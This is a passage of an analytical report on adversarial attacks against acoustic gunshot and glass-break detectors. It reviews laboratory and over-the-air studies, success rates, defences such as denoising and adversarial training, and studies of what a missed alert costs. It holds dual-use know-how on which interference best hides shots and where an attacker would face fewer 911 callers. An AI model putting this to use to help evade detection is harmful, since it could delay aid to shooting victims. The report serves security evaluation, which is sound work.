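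Relative to the recording, even the quieter changes in the thesis had hundreds of times more power than the designed changes that fooled the competition networks almost every time. The comparison is rough because the networks and recordings were different, but it suggests that an attacker without access to the model must make a much louder change and still fails more often.

### False alarms came more easily than misses

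An attacker might want to hide a gunshot or trigger a false alarm. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Audio Surveillance Systems*, Ntalampiras (2022) tried both on the same network. He trained it to sort sounds into gunshots, car crashes and ordinary city background, using recordings from professional sound-effects collections. It classified 99.1% of the clean recordings correctly and never labeled a gunshot as background.

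He then altered the spectrograms with four standard attacks. The best one made the classifier label ordinary background as a gunshot or a crash almost every time. Hiding a gunshot or a crash was much harder. The most successful attack did so in about 15% of cases, and only at the greatest strength he tested.

Ntalampiras suggests that the difference "might be associated with the inherent difficulty in smoothing clipping sound events". Clipping happens when a sound is too loud for the recording equipment, which cuts off its peaks. A gunshot fills the spectrogram with a sudden, strong burst across many frequencies that a small change cannot easily flatten. Adding a few traces of a bang to the sound of a passing motorcycle takes a smaller change. His example pictures fit this idea, because the attacks tended to add energy to the spectrogram instead of distorting what was already there.

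Subramanian and colleagues' tests on musical sounds only partly support the idea that abrupt sounds are harder to disguise. Of the six instruments they compared, the snare drum, a sharp bang like a gunshot, needed the largest change before a network mistook it for something else. But the bass drum, which also starts abruptly, needed no larger a change than a cello or a clarinet, so if abruptness matters, other properties must matter too.

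There are several reasons not to treat 15% as a ceiling:

- The figure combines gunshots and car crashes. Gunshots made up about 54% of the hazardous audio, so if clips were of similar length, the rate for gunshots alone could lie anywhere between 0 and 28%.
- The most successful method makes its change in a single step. It did better than a method that repeats the same kind of step many times, although repetition should normally help. The repeated attack may not have been working at full strength.
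- Du and colleagues hid threatening sounds from other classifiers in at least 80% of cases, with less information about the model.

Ntalampiras assumes an attacker who does not know the model, but all four methods use gradients, which measure how the classifier's output changes with each part of the input. An attacker can calculate gradients only from the model itself or from a substitute, and the paper describes no substitute. If Ntalampiras used the model itself, the attack had full access and still hid few of the sounds. He also changed the spectrogram directly, whereas a real attacker would have to create a sound that produces the altered spectrogram.

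The network was also less confident about the induced false alarms than about untouched background, so a low confidence score might help an operator notice them. But when an attack hid a hazardous sound, the network was about as confident as before the attack. Ntalampiras concludes that misses need a different defence.

The noise experiments show the imbalance is not universal. White noise caused almost only misses in one convolutional network but many false alarms in the recurrent one. Du and colleagues tested only whether threatening sounds could be misclassified as harmless, so their results can't show whether false alarms would have been even easier to cause.

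### Removing one sound from a busy recording

The attacks described so far change the label of a whole clip. On a street, a gunshot may overlap with speech, a siren and passing cars, and some detectors report each sound with its start and end times. Deleting every sound from the output would attract attention, so *Mirage Fools the Ear, Mute Hides the Truth* (Su, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tries to delete or insert one chosen event and leave the rest of the output unchanged.

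The method assumes full access to the model. It rewards the intended change in the output and penalises any other change. The added sound covers only the seconds in which the targeted event should appear or disappear. The researchers tested the method on 1,000 samples, using one older network and one newer transformer-based network. The recordings came from two public collections, neither of which is a gunshot collection.

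On the older network, the attack changed 82% of the targeted frames (short slices of time) and 5% of the output it was supposed to leave unchanged. On the newer network, it changed 92% of the targeted frames and 0.7% of the other output. An older method changed more of the targeted frames, 91% on the older network and 99% on the newer one, but it also changed more of the other output.

The abstract instead reports "editing precision" of 94.56% and 99.11%. This measure counts all the output that the attack correctly changed or correctly left alone:

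editing precision = w · s + (1 − w) · (1 − u)

Here w is the targeted share of the output, s is the success rate on that share, and u is the share of the remaining output that changed by mistake. The published figures imply that w was only about 2% for the older network and 3% for the newer one, so an attack that did nothing would have scored about 98% and 97%. On the older network, that is higher than the new method's score. The success rates of 82% and 92% are much better evidence of what the attack can do.

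These figures combine deletions with insertions, so they do not give a success rate for hiding an event. The appendix has results for up to ten simultaneous edits but no separate figures for deletions. If half the edits were deletions and every insertion succeeded completely, the success rate for deletions would be 64% on the older network and 84% on the newer one. The rates for deletions and insertions might well be far apart, since Ntalampiras found it much harder to hide a sound than to add one.

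A high share of changed frames also doesn't necessarily mean a miss. If an attack removes 82% of a three-second event, about half a second remains on average. A detector that reports any half-second of gunfire might still send an alert.

Su and colleagues describe the older network as more robust, possibly because it combines several models. But they allowed the attack a larger change on the newer network, so the comparison is unfair. In the Piraeus thesis, by contrast, transformers were among the more robust designs. Neither result is a good reason to prefer one type of network for gunshots.

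### Why the success rates differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the way researchers count success.

| Study | Attacker's knowledge | What counts as success | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dos Santos and Nilizadeh | None | The network misses a gunshot | About 99% |
| Dos Santos and colleagues | None | The network misses a gunshot | 100% and 89% on two networks |
| Subramanian and colleagues | Full | Any wrong label among 41 classes | Over 99% |
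| Du and colleagues | Confidence scores | A threatening sound gets a chosen harmless label | 93% |
| Ntalampiras | None according to the paper, but the methods need gradients | A gunshot or crash becomes background | About 15% |
| Su and colleagues | Full | A time slice changes as intended, by deletion or insertion | 92% |
| Alexandropoulos | No access to the inside of the model | A wrong label | 76% |

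Causing any of 40 wrong labels is easier than causing a particular one, because the attacker can take whichever is closest. In a test with many classes, relabelling a gunshot as a firework counts as a successful attack. Relabelling it as a car crash would not count as one in Ntalampiras's three-class test, and an operator would still receive a warning of something serious.

The experiments also set different limits on how much the audio could be changed. Dos Santos and Nilizadeh deliberately allowed audible noise, because people nearby might take it for traffic or music, while Subramanian and colleagues looked for changes that nobody would hear. Near-total failure under heavy noise is therefore a different finding from near-total failure under a tiny designed change, even though the percentages are almost the same.

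A difference in effort probably explains some of the gap between 15% and 93%. The program built by Du and colleagues works on each clip for minutes, guided by repeated outputs from the classifier, while Ntalampiras's most successful method for hiding sounds makes only one calculated change. The classifiers also differed, and nobody has run both attacks on the same network with the same gunshots, so it is unclear how much each factor contributes.

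### Defences in the laboratory

Training on noisy clips produced the largest improvement against white noise, though the network may have learned a shortcut. Dos Santos and Nilizadeh also tried to remove the noise before classification. Their program estimates the noise from the clip itself, since a defender would not have a separate sample of the attacker's noise. For gunshots, this raised accuracy only from 0.50 to 0.57 at the strongest noise level. A gunshot is a short burst across many frequencies, so the program may not separate it well from the noise.

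For breaking glass, denoising raised accuracy from 0.61 to 0.98 at the strongest noise level, although the paper's text mentions only modest gains. At one weaker level, it reduced accuracy from 0.93 to 0.57. With results this inconsistent, denoising would need much more testing before anyone relied on it as a defence.

Su and colleagues tested defences that blur the attacker's carefully shaped change to the recording. Downsampling discards the highest frequencies, and smoothing replaces each value with the average or median of its neighbours. The table shows the share of targeted frames that the attack still changed.

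| Defence | Older network | Newer network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 92% |
| Downsampling | 72% | 51% |
| Random noise | 80% | 81% |
| Smoothing by average | 71% | 63% |
| Smoothing by median | 76% | 57% |

The defences helped the newer network more, but the attack still changed at least half of the targeted frames. Random noise helped little here, although it worked best for Subramanian and colleagues. Their attacks made much weaker changes, which noise can cover more easily. The attack by Su and colleagues added a louder sound, particularly on the newer network.

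Adversarial training, which adds examples of the attack to the training set, has worked well on speech. Du and colleagues used it to reduce their attack's success rate from at least 94% to between 18 and 23%, while accuracy on clean recordings fell by no more than about two percentage points. They didn't repeat the test with gunshots or other sound events. They also warn that the defender needs examples of the attack, and that an attacker can change the method once the defender has trained against it.

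In the Piraeus thesis, a second network cleaned each recording before classification. This reduced the attacks' success rates by 5 to 10%, with no noticeable loss of accuracy on clean recordings. Alexandropoulos also compared the classifier's answers before and after cleaning, and flagged a recording as suspicious if they differed. Every flagged recording had been altered, but the check found only about 34% of the altered recordings. The check could help confirm an attack, but a recording that passes it may still have been altered.

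A defence can also cause ordinary misses, because it processes every recording, not just altered ones. Subramanian and colleagues found that adding noise repaired 74% of the altered clips but also changed the labels of 13% of the clean ones. Reducing the sampling rate changed the labels of 8 to 45% of the clean clips, depending on how much of the sound it removed.

Suppose a detector receives 10,000 real gunshots and somebody has tampered with ten of them. If the percentages for all 41 classes also held for gunshots, the added noise would recover about seven of the ten but change the labels of about 1,330 untouched shots. Adding noise as a defence makes sense only if attacks are common, or if the developer first trains the network to recognise gunshots in the same noise.

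## Do the laboratory results carry over to detectors in use?

Nobody has shown publicly that the laboratory results carry over to a city's gunshot detection network. A brief search of the web and research papers found no documented case of someone deliberately making such a network miss a shot, and no public test in which researchers tried. The only field test available for this report used smart speakers that listen for breaking glass, and it was too small to support firm conclusions. The remaining evidence comes from systems that recognise speech or identify who is talking, which researchers have attacked with sound that travelled through a room.

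The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none has happened. Public disputes about ShotSpotter usually start from an alert. ABA Journal's *Public defenders say modified ShotSpotter coordinates were used to implicate client* mentions 190 court cases with ShotSpotter evidence and describes a complaint that analysts sometimes change results after police ask for a review. An induced miss would produce no alert for lawyers to argue about, and police who learned of the shooting would probably take the missing alert for an ordinary miss.

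Public tests of deliberate interference are lacking because outsiders don't have the software. *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method* (Max, 2023) calls the technology "untested and unvetted". That is too strong for ordinary detection, which SoundThinking has tested with live fire in Pittsburgh. It does fit the public record on deliberate interference, though the company may have run tests it hasn't published.

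### The test with breaking glass

In the field test, dos Santos and Nilizadeh used the noise from their laboratory experiments in a real room in San Jose, California. They broke 48 bottles, cups and plates near Google's Nest smart speakers and played 15 recordings of breaking glass through loudspeakers.

| Sound | Background | Attempts | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded glass | Quiet | 15 | 0 |
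| Real glass | Quiet | 18 | 6 (33%) |
| Real glass | Everyday noise | 18 | 2 (11%) |
| Real glass | White noise | 12 | 1 (8%) |

Detection was lower with noise, but there were few trials. By Fisher's exact test, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large is about 0.23 for everyday noise and 0.19 for white noise. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. Combining the two kinds of noise gives 3 detections in 30 attempts and a probability of about 0.06. Noise may well have reduced detection, but reliably showing a fall from 33% to 11% would take roughly 55 breakages in each condition.

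The paper claims more than its results show. Its introduction reports that the real devices' performance fell by nearly 100% in the worst case, but the table shows a three-quarters drop, from 33% to 8%. The conclusion calls their performance good under ideal conditions, although they missed 12 of 18 real breakages with no added noise. Those conditions were not quite ideal either, since the "quiet" room measured 60 decibels, about the level of ordinary conversation.

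The sound that reached the devices was probably clear enough to identify. Phones next to them recorded the breakages, and the researchers' own network correctly classified a sample of 75 of these recordings, none of them from the white-noise session. But that network only had to distinguish breaking glass from pumps, fans, valves, music and children playing. Google has to avoid false alarms in many homes where people drop cutlery and slam cupboards, so it may have set a high threshold.

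The clearest difference in the test was between real and recorded breaking glass. The devices detected 6 of 18 real breakages and none of the 15 recordings, a difference that chance would produce only about 2% of the time. Dos Santos and Nilizadeh conclude that Google calibrated the devices for real sounds, but it may also be that a small loudspeaker can't reproduce the sharp start of breaking glass. Either way, most over-the-air research replays recordings, so it may be a poor guide to how detectors respond to real events.

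Dos Santos and Nilizadeh write that they can't responsibly claim their results fully generalise. There is even less basis for applying the results to gunfire, because these devices monitored only for breaking glass, and a gunshot is louder and much shorter than that sound.

### When the sound has to cross a room

*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) reports that most attack studies on voice systems are done entirely on a computer. It says this matters because the changes an attack makes to the audio are so small that a timing shift of less than a millisecond during recording can spoil them. *Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples with Logit Noising* (2021) describes a defence that adds artificial echoes to a recording because echoes also weaken the attack, but it notes that attacks designed for playback are sturdier than those designed for files.

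The experiment most like an attack on a gunshot detector used spoken words. In *AudiDoS*, Gong, Ramos and colleagues (2019) tried to stop a classifier, to which they had full access, from recognising 35 common English words. They played the added sound from a separate device while the words were playing, so the two mixed in the air, as a gunshot and an added sound would. They played 100 words through a smartphone and through a portable speaker, and compared the results with the same attack carried out within an audio file.

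| Errors by the classifier | File | Smartphone | Portable speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added sound | 3% | 37% | 20% |
| Random noise | 27% | 48% | 48% |
| Designed sound | 81% | 78% | 74% |

Comparing only the bottom row, the attack seems to have lost almost nothing. But the classifier made many more errors over the air even when nobody was attacking it, and the attack can't take credit for those. A fairer measure is the share of otherwise recognisable words that the attack spoiled:

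share spoiled = (errors with attack − errors without) / (1 − errors without)

By this formula, which assumes that the attack never corrects a word by accident, the share is 80% in the file, 65% with the smartphone and 68% with the portable speaker. For a weaker version of the designed sound, the share fell from 74% in the file to 49% with the smartphone and 65% with the portable speaker. With 100 words per test, each error rate could be off by nearly ten percentage points, but the attack was consistently weaker outside the file and still did considerably more damage than random noise.

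Tests on audio files also make an attack look more effective because the researcher can align the added sound exactly with the target. When Gong and colleagues removed that alignment in a larger test on files, the error rate fell from 87% to 78% for the stronger version of the attack and from 75% to 63% for the weaker one. Most of the gunshot experiments relied on the same exact alignment. Su and colleagues, for instance, motivate their attack with a break-in where a detector fails to report a forced door, but they fitted the changes they tested to existing clips.

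Some attacks work as well after being played aloud as they do in the original file. In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025) attacked four models that verify a speaker's identity. An attack succeeded if the model accepted one person's voice as another's. With full access to the model, every attack succeeded when the audio file was fed to it directly. The researchers then played the altered speech in a soundproof studio and recorded it on phones. The success rate dropped to 33.5% on one model but stayed at 100% on the other three.

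The attack vulnerable to playback was the one on the model that takes raw audio. The other three models use a summary of the spectrum modelled on human hearing, and Wang, Lei and colleagues think this summary changes less when sound passes through a loudspeaker and a microphone. If that is right, playback might also weaken attacks on spectrogram-based gunshot classifiers less than attacks on raw-audio ones, though nobody has tested this with gunshots. When the researchers designed the attack to account for playback, its success rate on the raw-audio model rose from 33.5% to 66.9%.

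A more recent test on speech recognition, reported in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), supports the same conclusion. Researchers played 100 English utterances through a loudspeaker and recorded them on smartphones. The software got 7.45% of the words wrong in unaltered speech and 78.23% in altered speech. The researchers call this an initial validation and leave other rooms, distances and noise levels for later work.

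These two studies made the problem easier than it would be for gunfire. In each, the researchers altered a complete recording and played it from one loudspeaker, so the speech and the change travelled the same path and picked up the same echoes. With a gunshot, the added sound would come from a different place and travel a different path. Gong and colleagues used separate sources, but everything stood on one desk in an office. An attack on speech also has seconds of audio to work with, whereas a muzzle blast is over in milliseconds. The research is good evidence that an attack can survive playback, but it gives no usable success rate for hiding a shot outdoors.

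### Several sensors record the same shot

Each experiment on a gunshot classifier gave it a single recording, whereas a city network has several recordings of the same shot. The researcher in a digital test also chooses how loud the added sound is compared with the shot, but in a city that ratio differs at every sensor, as do the echoes.

ShotSpotter's classifier assesses two sensors' recordings of an incident and combines the results. In a hypothetical case, an added sound hides the shot in 80% of recordings, and the system accepts an incident if either recording passes. The attack would then hide 64% of shots (0.8 × 0.8) if the two results were independent, and 80% if they always agreed. The figure would probably be between these, because the same network classifies both recordings and tends to make the same mistakes on both. SoundThinking hasn't published its actual rule for combining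 results in enough detail to use it in this calculation.

The classifier also receives information about the whole incident, which the research models lacked. Changing the sound at one microphone might leave most of that information intact. It might also make the incident as a whole look odd, which could lead the classifier to reject it. Tests on sound alone can't show which effect would be stronger.

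### The model is unknown and can change

Two classifiers with almost the same design can react very differently, as the convolutional networks did in the white-noise experiments. Similarly, Wang, Lei and colleagues say that training the same model on different data, or with a different objective, can substantially alter which designed changes fool it.

A result on one model is weak evidence about a commercial detector, and a result on the detector's current version may not hold after the supplier retrains it. An update could remove a weakness, leave it in place or introduce a new one. To keep an estimate current, testers would have to repeat the test on each version.

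Attacks succeed less often on unfamiliar models, but the size of the drop varies widely. In tests by Subramanian and colleagues, changes designed to fool one sound classifier rarely fooled another. In the speaker-verification study, changes prepared on other models fooled an unfamiliar one 11 to 89% of the time when supplied as audio files. Playing them across a room lowered those rates by only 2 to 13 percentage points, so not knowing the model usually reduced the attack's success more than playback did.

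Commercial products are also vulnerable. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) presents a tool meant to protect private conversations by altering speech so that recognition software can't transcribe it. The researchers tested it over the air on Google Assistant, Amazon Alexa and Apple Siri, without knowing how they work internally. They report that it performed well on all three, though less so as the sound travelled further. They used only ten altered clips for each method they compared, and played each clip three times.

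### Which sounds reach a reviewer?

The laboratory tests did not include human reviewers like those ShotSpotter uses. A reviewer would probably still recognise a shot with a barely audible change, because the change exploits a particular network and doesn't mislead a human listener. Loud noise is a harder case because it can also mask the details a listener needs.

Reviewers can rescue a shot only if the software passes it on, however, and the software removes most sounds first. SoundThinking gives these figures in an article about safety on the Fourth of July:

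| Step | Number of incidents |
|---|---|
| Three or more sensors detected the sound, and the system located it | 972,242 |
| The software dismissed it | Nearly 862,000 |
| Reviewers received it | Just over 110,000 |
| Police received an alert | 2,117 |

The software dismissed about 89% of the located sounds before anyone listened to them, and reviewers rejected about 98% of the rest. If the figures cover the holiday itself, fireworks probably made up an unusually large share of the sounds.

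The company says that the software dismissed these sounds "accurately", but with so many dismissals, even a very small error rate would matter. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one dismissed sound in 1,000 was real gunfire. The software would then have rejected about 862 real shootings. Even if all 2,117 alerts were correct and the reviewers never rejected a real shot, it would have missed 29% of the gunfire that the network had located. The true error rate could be far lower, but measuring it would require checking a large sample of dismissed recordings against independent evidence.

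Accounts of the process don't fully agree. The New York City Comptroller's audit says that reviewers analyse each recorded alert, and that most of the activity the sensors detect is reviewed and dismissed. That fits the company's figures only if the auditors were describing the sounds left after the software had filtered them.

However, the filter lets through some sounds that the software labels as harmless. The sound that a reviewer relabelled in the Chicago murder case had come through as a "possible firework", according to an account quoted in SoundThinking's *Motion for Leave to File Surreply* (2022). Associated Press' *Human role in gunshot tech* reports that reviewers also have "broad discretion" to overrule the software.

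It is unclear how often reviewers turn a rejected sound into an alert. The known override rate of about 10% may be out of date; the company didn't answer when the Associated Press asked whether it was still accurate. Applied to the 110,000 reviewed sounds, that rate would mean about 11,000 changes. At most 2,117 of those could have turned a rejected sound into an alert, because police received no more alerts than that. At least four-fifths of the changes would then have rejected a potential alert or replaced one harmless label with another. The override rate and the counts may come from different years, so this is only a rough indication that reviewers mostly remove false alarms.

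### From a fooled classifier to a missed shooting

An invented example shows how one weak stage affects the whole system. In ordinary use, the sensors pick up and locate 95% of real shots, the software passes on 97% of those, and the reviewer accepts 98% of what remains:

share missed = 1 − 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98 = 9.7%

Now someone interferes with the sound, and the software passes on only 50%:

share missed = 1 − 0.95 × 0.50 × 0.98 = 53%

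The excellent sensors and reviewer make almost no difference, because neither can restore a shot that the software has discarded. The laboratory results leave a wide range for the share of shots that interference could hide from the software. If it hid 15% of the shots that the software would otherwise pass on, as in Ntalampiras's most successful attack, the system would miss 23% of shots. If it hid 93%, as in one test by Du and colleagues, the system would miss 94%. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because neither rate comes from sound that travelled through the air.

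The example also assumes that the software discards every shot it fails to recognise. In practice, it may send some of them to the reviewer under another label, as it did in Chicago. If r is the share of unrecognised shots that still reach the reviewer, and the software recognises half of them, then

share missed = 1 − 0.95 × (0.50 + 0.50 · r) × 0.98

| Unrecognised shots that still reach the reviewer (r) | Shots missed |
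|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 30% |
| All | 7% |

The value of r matters as much as the success of the attack, and it can't be calculated from SoundThinking's figures. About 11% of all located sounds reached a reviewer, but the share should be higher for real gunshots if the software is reasonably good at recognising sounds that resemble gunfire. An altered shot might resemble gunfire less, which would lower r for the shots that most need review.

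The stages are also not independent. Interference that impairs the classifier might also make the sensors less likely to register the shot and the reviewer less sure of it. If the sensors' rate fell to 80% and the reviewer's to 90% in the example with no rescues, the system would miss 64% of shots. These percentages apply only to shots that someone interferes with. If that happened to one shot in 1,000, the citywide miss rate of 9.7% would rise by less than 0.1 percentage points, too little to notice in the yearly figures.

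### Detectors that work alone

A smart speaker has no distant sensors to compare with and usually no reviewer. If its classifier rejects a sound, the owner receives no alert, so fooling the classifier is enough to cause a miss. The over-the-air studies also resemble this case more closely, since they used one microphone in one room.

Indoor gunshot detectors vary in how much they depend on sound. If the sound classifier fails, a detector that sends an alert for either a bang or a flash can still respond to the flash, but one that requires both or relies on sound alone can't send an alert.

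An attack can also add less harm when a detector already misses many events. In San Jose, the Nest devices missed 12 of 18 breakages without any added noise, so an attack that blocked every detection could have caused only six more misses.

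## What would an induced miss cost?

An induced miss loses whatever a correct alert would have achieved beyond a 911 call or a passing patrol. Researchers have studied the effect of alerts in ordinary use by comparing shootings with and without an alert, or neighbourhoods with and without sensors. Alerts bring officers closer to the scene and help them recover casings and guns, but most studies find no effect on victims' survival, on arrests or on the number of shootings. A typical miss therefore probably does little harm. A miss matters more when nobody calls 911, and someone who plans to prevent an alert may well choose a place where nobody will call.

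### Reaching a wounded person

*Firearm Acoustic Detection in Hartford, Connecticut* (Gontarz, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to measuring the effect of a miss, because it compares patients whose shooting ShotSpotter detected with those whose shooting it missed. The study covers everyone who reached the city's three trauma centres with a gunshot wound between January 2016 and June 2018. Of 387 patients, 157 came by ambulance from within the city. Police and hospital staff separately matched these patients to ShotSpotter's records by time and place.

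| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 89 | 68 |
| Average time from ambulance activation to hospital | 19.3 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
| Patients who needed surgery | 32.6% | 36.8% |
| Patients who died | 14.6% | 19.1% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. But with so few patients, the true death rate among those with an alert could plausibly be anywhere from 16 percentage points lower to 7 points higher than among those without one.

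The design also leaves out the cases where an alert should matter most. The study measured time from when somebody activated the ambulance service, so it didn't record how long the victim had already been waiting. It excluded people who died at the scene, a group that would include anyone who bled to death because nobody knew about the shooting. It also excluded the 230 patients who did not come by ambulance from within the city.

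Earlier studies from Camden, New Jersey, and Oakland, California, were more favourable. According to Gontarz and colleagues' summary, Camden patients whose shootings had triggered an alert reached hospital sooner and died at a lower rate, although their injuries were more severe. Camden's police can drive victims to hospital, so an officer who arrives early can get them there sooner. Hartford's police normally leave that to an ambulance, and the city's paramedics did not receive the alerts.

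In Oakland, patients whose shootings triggered an alert also had more severe injuries but were no more likely to die, which might mean faster help saved some of them. But the network covered only about a fifth of the city, so the comparison may partly reflect differences between neighbourhoods. Shootings with many rounds may also be easier to detect and cause worse injuries.

Studies of police response times disagree partly because they start the clock at different moments. The time before an officer reaches the scene has three parts:

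time to arrival = time until someone reports the shot + time until dispatch + travel time

An alert mainly shortens the time between the shot and the report to police. If ShotSpotter reports a shot after one minute and a resident would have called after three, the alert saves two minutes even if the officers drive no faster. A study that measures only travel time can't detect that saving.

In Durham, North Carolina, the median response time fell by 1.2 minutes during a pilot, according to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Evaluation of Durham’s ShotSpotter Installation*. In Detroit, two research teams found no improvement, and Michigan Advance's *As Detroit weighs renewal, ShotSpotter data raises cost-benefit questions* (2026) reports that officers did not reach alerts significantly faster than 911 calls about gunfire. Detroit's police chief points out that the average time from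 alert to arrival fell from 8 minutes 8 seconds in 2024 to 6 minutes 49 seconds in 2025. Those figures show that officers got faster at answering alerts, but they don't compare alerts with 911 calls.

An induced miss would also deprive police of a precise location. Callers often give police poor information about what happened, as Piza et al. (2023) note, and someone indoors may know only the general direction of the shots. ShotSpotter gives a point on a map, and Chicago officers had instructions to search within 25 metres of it.

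### Casings, guns and the number of shootings

The broadest evaluation covers Kansas City, Missouri, and Chicago. In *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence*, Piza, Mohler and Carter reported its results to the National Institute of Justice, which paid for it. The researchers used a method called synthetic control. For each area with sensors, they combined areas without sensors into an artificial comparison area, weighted so that its past resembled that of the real one. The estimated effect is then

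effect = Y − Σ wⱼ · Yⱼ

where Y is, for example, the number of shootings in the area with sensors, Yⱼ is the number in comparison area j, and wⱼ is that area's weight.

Patrol car data from Chicago showed that officers stopped more often and closer to the reported gunfire when answering an alert than when answering a 911 call, according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance. Police also recovered more guns. Vital City's *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago* reports that police in Kansas City also collected more casings and other ballistic evidence. But shootings did not fall in either city, and police did not solve a larger share of gun crimes.

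Police can therefore lose evidence when a shot is missed, though it is less clear how often that evidence would have solved a case. Casings can also link shootings carried out with the same gun, so missing a shot that hurt nobody might deprive detectives of a lead in a more serious case. The Manhattan Institute, in a review favourable to the technology, counts such leads among its main benefits but warns that police must answer many alerts to find evidence of one shooting.

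The Philadelphia trial provides a stronger test because it assigned sensors to places at random. It used SENTRI, a different system that works with street cameras. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Studies Exploring Acoustic Gunshot Detection Systems’ Efficacy to Reduce Gun Violence* reports that police received 259% more notifications of gunfire but did not confirm significantly more incidents. It also lists a St. Louis study in which gun crime rose and fell in no consistent pattern in areas with and without ShotSpotter.

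Two studies found some reduction in violence. In Columbia, South Carolina, *Shootings, seizures, and speed* found that non-fatal shootings fell compared with areas without sensors, and police seized more guns. In Detroit, *The Trade-Offs of Gunshot Detection Technology* (Davis et al.) compared neighbourhoods that received ShotSpotter in March 2021 with those that did not receive it until October 2022. It found 6.5% less violent crime in the first group but 8.5% more non-violent crime. Neither result is statistically significant by the usual standard, so the abstract's statement that the technology "reduces violent crime" is too confident.

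Both studies use a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (A_after − A_before) − (B_after − B_before)

Suppose shootings fall from 100 to 80 in the areas with sensors and from 100 to 95 in the comparison areas. The estimated effect is 15 fewer shootings. This is right only if shootings would have fallen equally in both areas without the sensors. If police put the sensors where violence had just peaked, violence might have fallen faster there anyway. Synthetic control reduces this problem by matching the areas' earlier histories of shootings, which may explain why the larger evaluation found no effect.

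| City | Comparison | Response and evidence | Effect on crime | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas City | Weighted mix of other areas | More casings and guns recovered | None on crimes with confirmed victims | Vital City |
| Chicago | Weighted mix of other areas | Officers stop closer; more guns recovered | None on shootings | Crime and Justice Research Alliance |
| Philadelphia | Random assignment | More notifications, but no significant rise in confirmed incidents | Not the main outcome | Center for Problem-Oriented Policing |
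| Detroit | Areas with earlier and later coverage | No change in travel time or cases solved | Violent crime 6.5% lower, but not conclusive | Davis et al. |
| Columbia | Areas with and without sensors | More guns seized | Fewer non-fatal shootings | *Shootings, seizures, and speed* |

Chicago's decision to switch off ShotSpotter in September 2024 provided a rough test of losing acoustic detection. Homicides in the affected neighbourhoods fell by more than 32% in the next nine months compared with the previous nine, according to an analysis reported in WTTW News' *CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides* (2026). The fall contradicts predictions that violence would surge, but it is weak evidence about ShotSpotter's effect because only the earlier period included a full summer, when shootings are usually more common.

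### If somebody calls, and if nobody does

When a resident calls 911, a miss costs a few minutes and a precise location. When nobody calls, it can cost the whole response. Let q be the probability that somebody calls. Then

expected delay = q · (delay with a call) + (1 − q) · (delay without one)

Records from Chicago suggest a range for q when there is a victim. Of the victims whom police helped after an alert, someone called 911 for 94% in one set of records and 77% in another. Suppose a miss delays help by two minutes if somebody calls and by an hour if nobody does. If somebody calls in 94% of cases, the average delay is about five and a half minutes, and the other 6% account for nearly two-thirds of it. If somebody calls in 77%, the average is about 15 minutes.

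In Durham's pilot area, residents called 911 about 50 of the 52 serious incidents, and the network sent an alert for 26. So at most two of those 26 alerts (8%) can have been the only warning. Of all confirmed gunshots, 26% had only an alert, 34% had both an alert and a call, and 40% had only a call. If the network had missed one of the confirmed gunshots it detected, there would have been a 43% chance (26% / 60%) that nobody called 911 about it.

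WBEZ (2024) reported that Chicago police were also more likely to give aid to a victim when an alert came with a 911 call than when there was only an alert. This is probably because people are more likely to call when somebody is hurt.

Most gunfire hurts nobody and goes unreported. The economists Carr and Doleac estimate that residents report only about 12% of it, while SoundThinking puts the unreported share at 60 to 90%. *Is Gun Violence Contagious?* (2016) cites evidence that acoustic systems record two to four times as many incidents as 911 calls. Washington, DC's acoustic network recorded 6,668 gunshot events in 2011, while police recorded 577 assaults with firearms.

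As in the Dallas trial, false alarms would make these estimates of reporting too low. If residents called about 12% as many incidents as the network reported, but only half the alerts were real, the true reporting rate would be 24%:

share reported = calls / (alerts × precision)

A correction of that size would still leave most gunfire unreported. When police don't respond because of such a miss, there is usually no wounded person to find, so what they miss is the chance to collect casings.

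An attacker's choice of event could make these averages misleading. Unlike someone who fires a gun on impulse in a busy street, anyone who prepares to prevent an alert also has a reason to avoid witnesses who might call, so q may be much lower for an induced miss than for an ordinary one. No induced miss has been documented, so there are no data to estimate how much lower.

### Do residents stop calling?

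The sensors could also lower q. Residents who believe the network reports every shot may stop calling, and they can't tell when it has missed one.

A team that included Tian An Wong of the University of Michigan-Dearborn and Divya Ramjee of the Rochester Institute of Technology compared 911 calls about gunfire in Detroit before and after the first ShotSpotter deployment in 2021, using data from February 2018 to November 2022. Wong told The Conversation (2026) that calls initially dropped by 47% in the areas with sensors, then returned to their previous level after about a year. The University of Michigan's *ShotSpotter Fails on Its Own Claims* (2026), a briefing against renewing Detroit's contract, gives the drop as 42.1% a week. The study was still under peer review when Wong and Ramjee described it.

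The team also obtained police records on what happened after alerts:

| Outcome | Finding |
|---|---|
| Alerts from the first deployment | 5,853 |
| Alerts that led to at least one arrest | 2 (0.03%) |
| Alerts that led to the recovery of at least one gun | 798 (13.6%) |
| Officers' response times | No difference |
| Arrests for non-fatal shootings and homicides | No effect |

Nearly 800 alerts led to a gun but only two led to an arrest, which is odd. Police may not have linked later arrests to the original alert. Wong does not think arrest rates are a good measure of the system's success. The police chief has at different times credited ShotSpotter with 78 and 256 arrests in 2025, but those figures cover a later period and a larger area, and the researchers had not yet been able to check them.

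The briefing attributes the drop in calls to reduced reporting, not to reduced gunfire. That is plausible, and shots-fired calls also fell in the part of Kansas City with sensors. But calls would also drop if gunfire fell temporarily, or if dispatchers changed how they record a call about a shot that already has an alert.

The recovery is also hard to interpret. The City of Detroit (2022) reported in a leaflet that ShotSpotter recorded 43% fewer shots between mid-March and late August 2022 than in the same period of 2021. If calls were returning to normal while gunfire fell, residents must have been reporting a larger share of it. Alternatively, the network may have been missing more gunfire, in which case the real drop was smaller than 43%.

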